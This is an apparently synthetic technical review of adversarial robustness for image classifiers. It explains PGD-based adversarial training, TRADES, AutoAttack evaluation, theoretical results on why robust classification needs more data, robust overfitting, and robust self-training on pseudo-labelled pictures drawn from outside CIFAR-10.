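# Extra training data and auxiliary tasks for adversarial robustness, and what they cost

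## What adversarial robustness is and how it is trained and measured

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Ordinarily trained classifiers are very easy to fool. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists one that labels 94.78% of unaltered test pictures correctly, but 0% of the same pictures after an attack whose changes a person would hardly notice. The main remedy is to train the network on attacked pictures. This helps considerably, but attacks still succeed on many pictures. Researchers have tried to improve robustness further by adding training data or by training the network on additional tasks using the data it already has. Either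 approach requires additional labels, images or computing time.

### The attacker and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Whether a model is robust depends on what the attacker knows and how much they may change the input. Researchers specify both in advance in a threat model.

A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects its output. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, and either sends the network many trial inputs or prepares the attack on a substitute network and hopes it also works on the real one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked a robust classifier of small photographs in several ways. It classified 50.0% of the pictures correctly when the attack used its own weights, 64.2% when the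 same attack used a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it used a copy trained only on unaltered pictures. Published robustness scores are usually for white-box attacks, which are harder to resist.

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make. To state it one needs a way of measuring the size of a change to thousands of numbers at once, and two are common:

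- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number.
- The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the change: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Computers store each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The standard l-infinity budget for small photographs is 8/255, or about 0.031. An attacker may therefore change a colour value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and may change every other value in the picture by up to the same amount. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values.

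An l2 budget instead limits the overall size of the change, which the attacker can divide among the colour values. With the common budget of 0.5, the attacker could move one value by about 127 of its 255 steps and leave the rest alone, or move all 3,072 values by a little over two steps each. Scores under the two norms are not comparable, and a score means very little unless its norm and budget are given.

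### Training on attacked inputs

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside this objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is a picture, y its label and δ the change that the attacker adds. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause with an allowed change, and the outer minimum is the lowest that the trainer can make this worst-case loss by adjusting the weights. If the inner maximum were small for every picture, no attack within the budget could succeed.

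For a large network nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which climbs the loss in small steps (the "descent" in the name is descent on the negative of the loss). It starts from a random change within the budget and then repeats

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y))\big)$$

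In each step, the attack runs the altered picture through the network and works out, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It moves each value in that direction by a fixed amount α. Then it projects, which for the l-infinity norm means cutting back any change that exceeds the budget. Suppose α is 2/255 and the random start has raised some colour value by 3. If the gradient points upwards three times in a row, the change goes to 5, then 7, then 9, and the projection cuts the 9 back to 8. PGD-10 is this attack with ten steps. Ten steps of 2 add up to 20, enough for a value to cross the whole allowed range of 16 if the gradient keeps pointing one way.

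Adversarial training runs the attack inside the training loop. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training pictures with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each picture.
3. Calculate the loss on the attacked pictures, using the original labels.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, and go on to the next batch.

The attack has to start again each time the weights change, because a change to the input that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. Each training step therefore takes several times as much computation as an ordinary one.

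The worst-case change to an input shifts whenever the weights do, so it is not obvious that this procedure solves the min-max problem. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient of the loss at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not hold here, because neural networks contain functions with kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The support is therefore partly empirical. The loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training, and 100,000 random restarts of PGD on a given picture ended at very similar loss values, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse changes.

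The quality of the attack used in training matters, and so does the size of the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained with one large gradient step instead of several small ones, the network overfitted to the narrow set of changes that attack produces and had no robustness to PGD. Their smallest networks, when trained against PGD, assigned every picture to the same class.

Many later methods use a different loss, TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019). TRADES adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture to a weighted penalty for how much the network's output changes when an attacker alters that picture. The penalty compares two outputs of the network, so it needs no label, which is important when labels are scarce.

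The split follows from the fact that robust error is natural error plus what Zhang and colleagues call boundary error. Natural error counts the inputs a classifier already gets wrong, and boundary error counts those it gets right but an attacker can push across the boundary between two classes. Zhang and colleagues also construct an example in which the classifier with lower natural error has higher robust error. The inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, divided into strips of width ε, and the correct label alternates from strip to strip. A classifier that gets every point right has no natural error, but an attacker with budget ε can push any point into the next strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker. Classes of real photographs do not alternate this finely, and experiments are needed to determine how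 much accuracy robustness requires giving up on them.

### What a robustness score means

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The definition includes the attack because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and stronger attacks lower the bound. The photograph classifier of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps and 45.8% against PGD with twenty.

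Those declines are fairly small. Gradient masking, in which the network's gradients mislead the attack even though adversarial examples exist, causes much larger overestimates of robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how easily this can happen. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant leaves the top class the same for every picture, so the classifier is no more robust than before. But its confidence in that class becomes so close to 100% that the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic, and PGD has no direction in which to move. They found a published model with this problem that kept about 80% accuracy against a PGD attack on cross-entropy but only about 40% against a better set of attacks.

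That better set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled so that nobody would have to tune an attack by hand for each new defence. It has four parts:

- a version of PGD on cross-entropy that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same attack on a different loss, which divides the gap between class scores by another such gap, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect;
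- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error;
- Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and never uses a gradient.

AutoAttack counts a picture as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One model had 89.48% accuracy against the first of the four attacks and 0.00% against the second.

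This is why a score against PGD-10 is weaker evidence than one against AutoAttack. PGD-10 takes few steps of a fixed size, usually maximizes the loss that is easiest to mask, and is often the same attack used in training. For a network with no masking, the two scores can be close. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, report a difference of about one percentage point for a 40-step PGD attack with a better loss. But the PGD score alone does not show whether a network has masking.

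AutoAttack also has limits, since a defence can happen to defeat its four attacks. A stricter test is an adaptive attack, which someone designs for a particular defence after studying how it works. The leaderboard's maintainers invite outsiders to submit such attacks, as they explain in the accompanying paper, *RobustBench*.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model is provably correct and no change within the budget can alter its answer. It gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound. Randomized smoothing is one way to obtain such a proof. It runs the classifier on thousands of copies of the input with random noise added and returns the most common answer. A large enough majority guarantees that no small l2 change could alter the result. Certified models have tended to be much less accurate. One certified network on the leaderboard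 has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack score of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

### The data sets and the present standing

This research often uses two collections of small colour pictures, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. People chose and labelled them from a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, which later became a source of additional data. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has about 73,000 training pictures of digits and another 531,000 labelled extras. The extras are convenient for testing the effect of more data, because a researcher can hide their labels and compare results with and without them.

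On 2 April 2026, a network that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024 ranked first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy is 93.68% and its AutoAttack accuracy is 73.71%. It was trained on 300 million generated images, but the leaderboard lists it as using no extra data because that column doesn't count generated images. The second entry adds an operation to the same network and reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that operation lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, and the leaderboard ranks models by their lowest known robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (July 2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust models lose, counted 98 robust models on this leaderboard, none published after 2024. Stronger networks may exist that nobody has submitted.

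| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Pictures added to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | none |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | none |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | 84.92% | 53.08% | none |
| Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* | 89.69% | 59.53% | 500,000 real |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million generated |

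The scores are RobustBench's. The networks differ in size and in details of training, so added pictures do not explain all of the rise.

100% is not a sensible target either, because a budget of 8/255 is not quite small enough to guarantee that the right answer never changes. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack beat their network and showed the attacked versions to three people and OpenAI's GPT-4. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the object named in the label. If people could classify everything that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be about 90%. This figure is rough because the three people were members of the research team, but it puts the leading network about 17 points below human performance, while it is 26 points below 100%.

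There are two ways to give a network more to learn from during adversarial training. The first is to add examples. Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled photographs, which they labelled with an ordinary classifier, and others have added generated pictures. The second is to use the same examples to train the network on an auxiliary task as well as the target task, whose robustness matters. The auxiliary task needs only a small additional output section. *GAT* (Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed this as a way around the cost of collecting more data and training on it. One of its auxiliary tasks is to identify the angle by which a picture has been rotated, which a computer can label automatically. Others, such as identifying a patient's age or a further diagnosis from an X-ray, need labels from a person.

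## Why robust classification needs more examples

A classifier may need only a handful of examples to label ordinary inputs correctly, but many times more to label them correctly under attack. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for artificial data that form two clouds of points in a high-dimensional space. Their proof is the main theoretical reason to expect added data to improve robustness.

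### A model with two clouds

There are two equally common classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of d numbers:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z$$

Here θ is a fixed list of d numbers that the learner is not given, and the noise z consists of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Inputs of one class scatter around θ and inputs of the other around −θ. A larger σ spreads each class more widely, so the two overlap more.

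A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight, adds the products to get w·x, and outputs the sign of the total. A simple way to find good weights is to multiply each training input by its label, which turns it into a noisy copy of θ, and average the copies.

Against a linear classifier, the best attack with an l-infinity budget of ε moves each coordinate by ε in whichever direction hurts, so coordinate j costs the correct class ε|w_j|. The total cost is ε‖w‖₁, where the l1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The classifier therefore survives the attack exactly when y(w·x), its score for the correct class, is larger than ε‖w‖₁. Over random inputs this score has a normal distribution with mean w·θ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, which gives

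$$\text{robust error} = Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\theta - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw exceeds t. Q(0) is 50% and Q(2) is about 2.3%. Setting ε to zero gives the standard error, the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

### A worked example

Let every entry of θ be 1, with d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5. The weights are the average of n labelled examples. For a typical draw of the examples, the formula gives:

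| Training examples | Mean score w·θ | Attacker's gain ε‖w‖₁ | Spread σ‖w‖₂ | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,345 | 2,550 | 0.004% | nearly 100% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10,761 | 1,346 | nearly 0 | 71% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,529 | 935 | nearly 0 | 0.4% |
| unlimited (w = θ) | 10,000 | 5,000 | 500 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |

The last row shows that a robust classifier exists, so the only difficulty is finding it from examples. One example is enough for ordinary classification, but the resulting classifier has no adversarial robustness. With four examples, the robust error still varies by chance, usually between 65% and 77%.

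The l1 norm of the estimation noise causes the difference. With one example, each weight is 1 plus an error of about 5. These errors have random signs, so they mostly cancel in w·θ, leaving an uncertainty of about 500 on a total of 10,000. They can't cancel in ‖w‖₁ because it sums absolute values. The average weight has a size of 4.07 instead of 1, so the attacker gains about four times as much as against the ideal classifier. The noise in an ordinary input aligns with the errors in the weights only by chance, but the attacker can exploit all 10,000 errors at once.

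The same formula shows where the square root of d comes from. When noise dominates, the average weight is about 0.8σ/√n in size. The classifier starts to withstand attacks when this drops below 1/ε, at roughly n = 0.64ε²σ². Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to the fourth root of d so that ordinary classification from one example stays about equally hard. This makes σ² grow as √d, and the number of examples needed for robustness grows with it. If d rises from 10,000 to 100 million and σ from 5 to 50, one example still gives a standard error of about 0.003%, but the number of examples needed to bring the robust error below 50% rises from five to about 480.

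### What no learning method can avoid

The example uses one way of choosing weights, and a cleverer method might need less data. Schmidt and colleagues therefore proved both upper and lower bounds on the amount of data needed. The constants c₁ and c₂ below do not depend on d, and their values differ between statements.

- **Standard classification.** If θ has length √d and σ is at most c₁d^(1/4), a single example gives a standard error of at most 1% with high probability.
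- **Enough data for robustness.** Under the same conditions, the average of n examples has a robust error of at most 1% once n reaches c₂ε²√d, for budgets between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. Below that range one example is enough.
- **Too little data for robustness.** Let σ equal c₁d^(1/4), and let θ itself be random, with standard normal entries. If n is at most c₂ε²√d / log d, every learning method has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d).

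An error of one half is no better than that of a classifier that gives the same answer to everything. For a fixed budget, robust classification therefore needs more examples than standard classification by a factor of order √d, up to a logarithm. (The budget of 0.5 in the worked example lies just outside the range of the second result, but the formula gives the same pattern there.)

The proof of the lower bound constructs an attack from the training data. Anyone who has seen the n training examples, including the attacker, can calculate the best estimate of θ. If no entry of this estimate is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from inputs of the positive class and add it to inputs of the negative class. For someone who knows only the training data, both classes then have the same distribution, centered at zero. The attacker needs only one fixed change per class to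 prevent every classifier trained on those examples from telling the classes apart, however much computing power went into it.

The logarithm weakens the lower bound at moderate dimensions. With the worked example's d and σ, the bound rules nothing out even for one training example, because it would require the largest of 10,000 standard normal draws to be below 2.55, and the largest is usually near 4. So the example shows only that averaging fails with so little data, and the theorem rules out every other method only at higher dimensions.

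Carmon and colleagues restated the gap for tasks where ordinary classification is already harder. If ordinary classification needs n₀ examples, robust classification needs about n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀). The multiplier on n₀ shrinks as n₀ grows, and there is a gap only if d is much larger than n₀/ε⁴. They also proved that the additional examples don't need labels.

### Data on which the gap disappears

The gap also depends on how the data is distributed. In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is either +1 or −1. Each class has a typical pattern of signs, and each coordinate of an input matches the pattern slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for standard classification, and linear classifiers again need about √d times as many to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 needs only one example to be robust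 at any attack budget below 1, because rounding restores the original input.

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, comes close to this model because most of its pixels are almost fully black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues added a rounding layer to a network for MNIST, the network needed far fewer examples to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour values are spread over the whole range. A defence that works on MNIST may therefore rely on a peculiarity of the digits, so its success there is weak evidence that it would work on photographs.

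### Experiments with image classifiers

To look for a gap in real data, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with each larger subset containing the smaller ones. They attacked the trained networks with 20 steps of PGD. For each subset size and attack budget, they reported the best accuracy over several network sizes and training budgets, so that one poor setting would not determine the result. On all three data sets, reaching a given accuracy took many more examples under attack than without one. The gap was clearest on SVHN, the largest of the three, where clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

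On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, learned to withstand attacks on nearly all its training pictures but had a robust accuracy of only 47% on the test pictures. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%. The difference between robust accuracy on training and test pictures, called the robust generalisation gap, was about 50 percentage points. A shortage of examples would produce this kind of gap, but the experiment cannot show that a better training method would have needed just as many.

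Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that part of the gap comes from training for too long. In ordinary deep learning, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off as training continues. Under adversarial training it rises, peaks and then falls, while accuracy on the attacked training pictures keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 the peak came just after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, the size of the weight changes, at 100 passes through the training set. They found the same decline on four data sets:

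| Data set | Budget (l-infinity) | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Smoother cuts in the learning rate did not help. Wider networks were more robust overall but lost accuracy in the same way. The remedy that needed the least computation was early stopping, or keeping the weights from the point in training when robust accuracy was highest. Choosing that point on the test images could inflate the reported accuracy, so Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images to choose it. A smaller network, ResNet-18, then reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% when the point was chosen on the test set.

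Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. TRADES's published robust accuracy of 56.6% came from an early checkpoint, and it fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues ran the training to the end. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same network design and attack. Much of the apparent progress since Mądry and colleagues came from the choice of when to stop training. A fair test of added data therefore has to use early stopping for the baseline too, or some of the measured gain will come from avoiding overfitting.

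Rice and colleagues ran such a comparison with ResNet-18. Several standard remedies for overfitting, including penalizing large weights, blanking out patches of the pictures, and blending pairs of pictures, gave lower final accuracy than early stopping alone. Only adding Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 machine-labelled pictures gave a clear improvement. Robust accuracy then peaked at 59.8%, about 6.5 points above early stopping without the extra pictures. This probably overstates the gain, because 59.8% is the highest accuracy on the test pictures after any training pass, and accuracy varied widely between passes, averaging 52.9% with a spread of 4.3 points over the last five.

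### When more data makes things worse

More data can also widen the gap between robust and ordinary models in clean loss, meaning loss on unaltered inputs. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) trained linear classifiers on two Gaussian clouds, using the loss −y(w·x) and a cap on the size of each weight. The effect of more data depended on how the attacker's budget ε compared with μ, the distance of a class centre from zero in each coordinate. If ε is larger than μ in every coordinate, the gap grows with every added example. If ε is smaller than μ in every coordinate, the gap grows at first and later shrinks to zero.

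Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, used the same setting to track the clean loss of the robust classifier alone. Their theorem describes three cases:

- With ε well below μ, the loss falls with every added example.
- With ε just below μ, it falls, rises and falls again (this case also requires the ratio of μ to the noise to be the same in every coordinate).
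- With ε at or above μ, it rises with every example once there are enough of them.

In the third case, ε exceeds μ, so the attacker can push the centre of one class past zero to the other class's side. The coordinate then does more harm than good under attack, and adversarial training should give it no weight. With few examples, noise sometimes makes the coordinate look strong enough to use. More examples correct that mistake, which improves the classifier's accuracy under attack but lowers it on unaltered inputs, where the coordinate would have helped.

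The second case does not hold as stated. Both papers use a formula for the trained weights that is wrong whenever the estimated centre is closer to zero than ε. For a single training example with x = 0.3 and y = +1, a budget of ε = 0.5 and a cap of 1, the formula gives a weight of −1, which has a worst-case loss of 0.8, but a weight of zero has a loss of 0. With the correct weights, clean loss falls with every added example for all budgets below μ, so the second case does not occur. The result for strong attackers still holds in both papers, as does the rise and fall of the difference that Chen and colleagues described.

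Min and colleagues also ran simulations with other losses, which do not depend on the formula. In one dimension, with μ and σ both equal to 1, the number of clean errors rose and then fell for budgets between 0.7 and 1. For a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for a wide margin between the classes, clean loss kept rising at a budget of 0.7 even though μ was 1. The effect can occur with weaker attackers than the corrected theorem covers. Neither paper measured robust accuracy or trained a neural network, so their results do not contradict the finding that robustness needs more data, but they are a reason to report clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy.

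Some loss of clean accuracy would remain even with unlimited data. In the two-cloud model, the best weight for unaltered inputs is proportional to θ_j, the class centre's value in coordinate j. The best weight under attack is proportional to θ_j moved towards zero by ε, stopping at zero. These two sets of weights point in the same direction when all entries of θ have the same size, as in the worked example, but generally not otherwise. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that this conflict exists for two Gaussian classes. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) also finds, in a related setting, that adversarial training leaves a fixed amount of avoidable clean error however much data there is, except in a special case.

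### How far the theory reaches

The two-cloud model cannot predict how many photographs a robust classifier needs. Taken literally, the condition from Carmon and colleagues means that CIFAR-10, with 3,072 colour values per picture, would show a gap only if ordinary classification needed far fewer than 192 examples. Real networks use 50,000, and the experiments still found a large gap. In practice, unlike in the model, neighbouring pixels are strongly related, each class contains many kinds of picture, and networks learn features far more complicated than an average. Schmidt and colleagues noted that their bound might not apply to real images if the noise is smaller than they assumed or if the learner starts with knowledge of what images look like. Some of that knowledge is already built into the design of image networks.

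Their clouds also overlap, which might explain the gap. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) weakens this explanation with a case in which the classes are well separated and linear classifiers still need more examples to be robust.

Two papers seem at first to contradict the gap. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, asked how many examples are enough whatever the data look like. For ordinary learning, that number depends on the VC dimension of a family of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. They proved that a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension is also enough for robust learning if some classifier in the family makes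 no robust errors. Hanneke and Shaeiri also proved a matching result without that assumption. Robust learning then needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning.

This result concerns the hardest possible data, so it doesn't contradict the √d gap. These linear classifiers have a VC dimension of d, so in 10,000 dimensions the guarantee requires at least tens of thousands of examples, with or without an attacker. The two-cloud data are far easier, needing one example for ordinary classification and about ten for robust classification. The guarantee doesn't reflect this difference because it must also hold for the hardest data.

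The 2026 results also require a different way of learning. Adversarial training produces a single classifier, and earlier work by Montasser and others had shown that this can fail however much data there is. The new methods use bagging, which trains many classifiers on random selections of the examples and takes a majority vote. An attacker may be able to fool each classifier with a different change to the input, but to defeat the vote, the attacker needs one change that fools half of them at once.

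This saves data but takes more computation. Montasser's method needs a number of training runs proportional to the dual VC dimension. For linear classifiers, this is about the same as the ordinary VC dimension, so the worked example would take on the order of 10,000 runs of adversarial training. For some other families, the dual VC dimension is exponentially larger, and Montasser proved that any method that relies on such runs can fail if it makes fewer of them, even with unlimited examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave turning the idea into a practical form of adversarial training to future work.

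Requiring less robustness can also reduce the amount of data needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers classifiers that must withstand most, but not all, of the changes within the budget. For some families of classifiers, this takes no more examples than ordinary learning, even when the share of changes allowed to succeed is very small. The guarantee is of little use against attacks like PGD, which search for the changes that succeed.

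## Real images from outside the training set

If a robust classifier needs more examples than an ordinary one, the obvious remedy is to collect more pictures, but few of the many pictures on the web have reliable labels. Two 2019 papers, one by Carmon and colleagues and the other *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* by Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, independently found that a network could provide nearly all the missing labels. Their scores were records at the time but are now far below the 73.71% at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Labelled pictures from data sets with different classes have produced smaller gains.

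### Robust self-training

Self-training is an old way of using unlabelled data, in which a classifier labels new examples and then learns from its own labels. The version that Carmon and colleagues proposed, robust self-training, uses a different kind of training in each stage:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled pictures, without attacking them.
2. Run it once on every unlabelled picture and record its answer as that picture's pseudo-label.
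3. Train a new network adversarially on the labelled and pseudo-labelled pictures together.

The new network minimizes

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L_{\text{robust}}(\theta,x,y) \;+\; w\sum_{(x,\tilde y)\in U} L_{\text{robust}}(\theta,x,\tilde y)$$

The first sum runs over the set D of labelled pictures and the second over the set U of ñ unlabelled pictures with their pseudo-labels ỹ. The weight w sets how much a pseudo-labelled picture counts. For the robust loss they used TRADES:

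$$L_{\text{robust}}(\theta,x,y) = -\log p_\theta(y\mid x) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

Here p_θ(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to class y. In the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how much the network's class probabilities change when an attacker changes x to x′. The coefficient β, set to 6, controls the term's weight. A wrong pseudo-label affects only the first term. It trains the network to predict the wrong class for an image, but the second term still trains it to give the same answer for every x′ the attacker can choose.

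For CIFAR-10 they had ten unlabelled pictures for every labelled one and set w to 0.1, so the two sets counted equally. In practice they filled each batch with 128 pictures from each set. A full run used each labelled picture about 100 times and each pseudo-labelled one about ten times.

### Why an ordinary classifier can provide the labels

The classifier in step 1 has no robustness, but it doesn't need any because it only labels unaltered pictures, which it does well. The adversarial training in step 3 then teaches the robust classifier to give the same label to every version of a picture that an attacker could make.

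The two-cloud model shows why this can work. In the worked example above, a classifier built from one labelled example had a robust error of nearly 100% but a standard error of 0.004%, or one mistake in 25,000. If it labels ten new examples, all ten labels will almost certainly be right. Averaging the ten examples using those labels then gives the same classifier as using true labels, with a robust error of about 0.4%, even though only the original example came with a label.

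Carmon and colleagues proved a general version. Let n₀ be the number of labelled examples needed for an ordinary classifier that is clearly better than chance, and let ε²√(d/n₀) be larger than some constant. With at least n₀ labelled examples and

$$\tilde n \;\ge\; 288\, n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

unlabelled ones, self-training has an expected robust error of at most 0.1%. With true labels on every example, their guarantee has the same form with 4 in place of 288. The number of examples therefore grows at the same rate with or without labels. The lower bound from Schmidt and colleagues, which assumes that every example has a label, rules out doing much better. Uesato and colleagues proved a similar theorem in which one labelled example is enough, provided the clouds overlap little.

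The proof also requires at least about 58% of the pseudo-labels to be right. Multiplying each unlabelled example by its pseudo-label and averaging gives γμ plus averaged noise. Here μ is the class centre, since θ now stands for the network's weights, and γ is the share of right pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. The proof needs γ to be at least 1/6, which gives the 58% figure. Wrong labels shorten γμ without changing its direction, and more examples reduce the noise.

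Training with less accurate labels takes more examples. If the mistakes are random, the number needed grows as 1/γ², where γ is the labeller's accuracy minus its error rate. A labeller that is right 90% of the time needs about 1.6 times as many examples as a perfect one, and a labeller that is right 75% of the time needs four times as many. Real mistakes aren't random, because the noise in an example affects whether the labeller gets it wrong. In this model, that dependence affects only one of the d directions, so it matters little when d is large. This isn't guaranteed to hold for photographs, where a labeller may consistently confuse cats with dogs.

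### Finding half a million pictures

CIFAR-10 was a convenient test because its pictures came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection since withdrawn. Its makers had typed keywords into image search engines and shrunk the results to 32 by 32 pixels. Most of its 79 million pictures belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the keywords are unreliable labels. Carmon and colleagues selected pictures as follows:

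1. They trained a classifier with eleven classes, the ten from CIFAR-10 and one for everything else. The examples of the eleventh class were a million random pictures whose keywords did not occur in CIFAR-10. The classifier could tell CIFAR-10 pictures from the rest 93.8% of the time.
2. They removed every picture that nearly duplicated a CIFAR-10 test picture, which left about 66 million.
3. For each of the ten classes, they kept the 50,000 pictures that the classifier assigned to it with the highest confidence.

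A separate network, trained only on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% accurate on its test pictures, then provided the pseudo-labels. Many of the pictures selected as frogs or deer were something else, and Carmon and colleagues guessed that 90 to 95% of all the selected pictures belonged to one of the ten classes. They left the errors in, partly because anyone using the method elsewhere would have similar ones. They also used CIFAR-10 test pictures when deciding how long to train the selection classifier. This leak is probably minor, since they did not tune the selection to identify the test pictures' classes.

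### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack was a version of PGD with 40 steps and five restarts, which Carmon and colleagues tuned to lower their own network's accuracy as much as possible.

| Training method | Unlabelled pictures | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES with early stopping | none | 54.1% | 84.5% |
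| TRADES, published network (slightly larger) | none | 55.4% | 84.9% |
| TRADES, with only the stability term on unlabelled pictures | 500,000 | 56.5% | 83.2% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 62.5% | 89.7% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 0% | 96.4% |

The gain is about 7 points over the published TRADES network, and more than 8 points for the same network design with early stopping. The "over 5 points" in the paper's summary compares robust self-training with the best earlier result, which used a network pretrained on ImageNet. AutoAttack later lowered all the scores, but robust self-training is still about 6.5 points ahead of TRADES on the leaderboard. The last row shows that new images don't improve robustness unless the final training is adversarial.

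The experiment in the third row tests whether pseudo-labels are needed, since the stability term can use unlabelled pictures directly. Dropping the pseudo-labels lost most of the gain. Carmon and colleagues suggest that a robust network's predictions keep changing during training and never become accurate enough on clean pictures to be good targets, whereas the ordinary classifier's predictions are fixed and accurate from the start.

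Altering the existing pictures did not help as much as adding new ones. With the self-training settings but no extra pictures, the network overfitted and ended at 47.5%. Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each picture, raised this to 51.2%. AutoAugment, a set of distortions chosen by an automatic search, gave 47.4%, although it is very effective in ordinary training.

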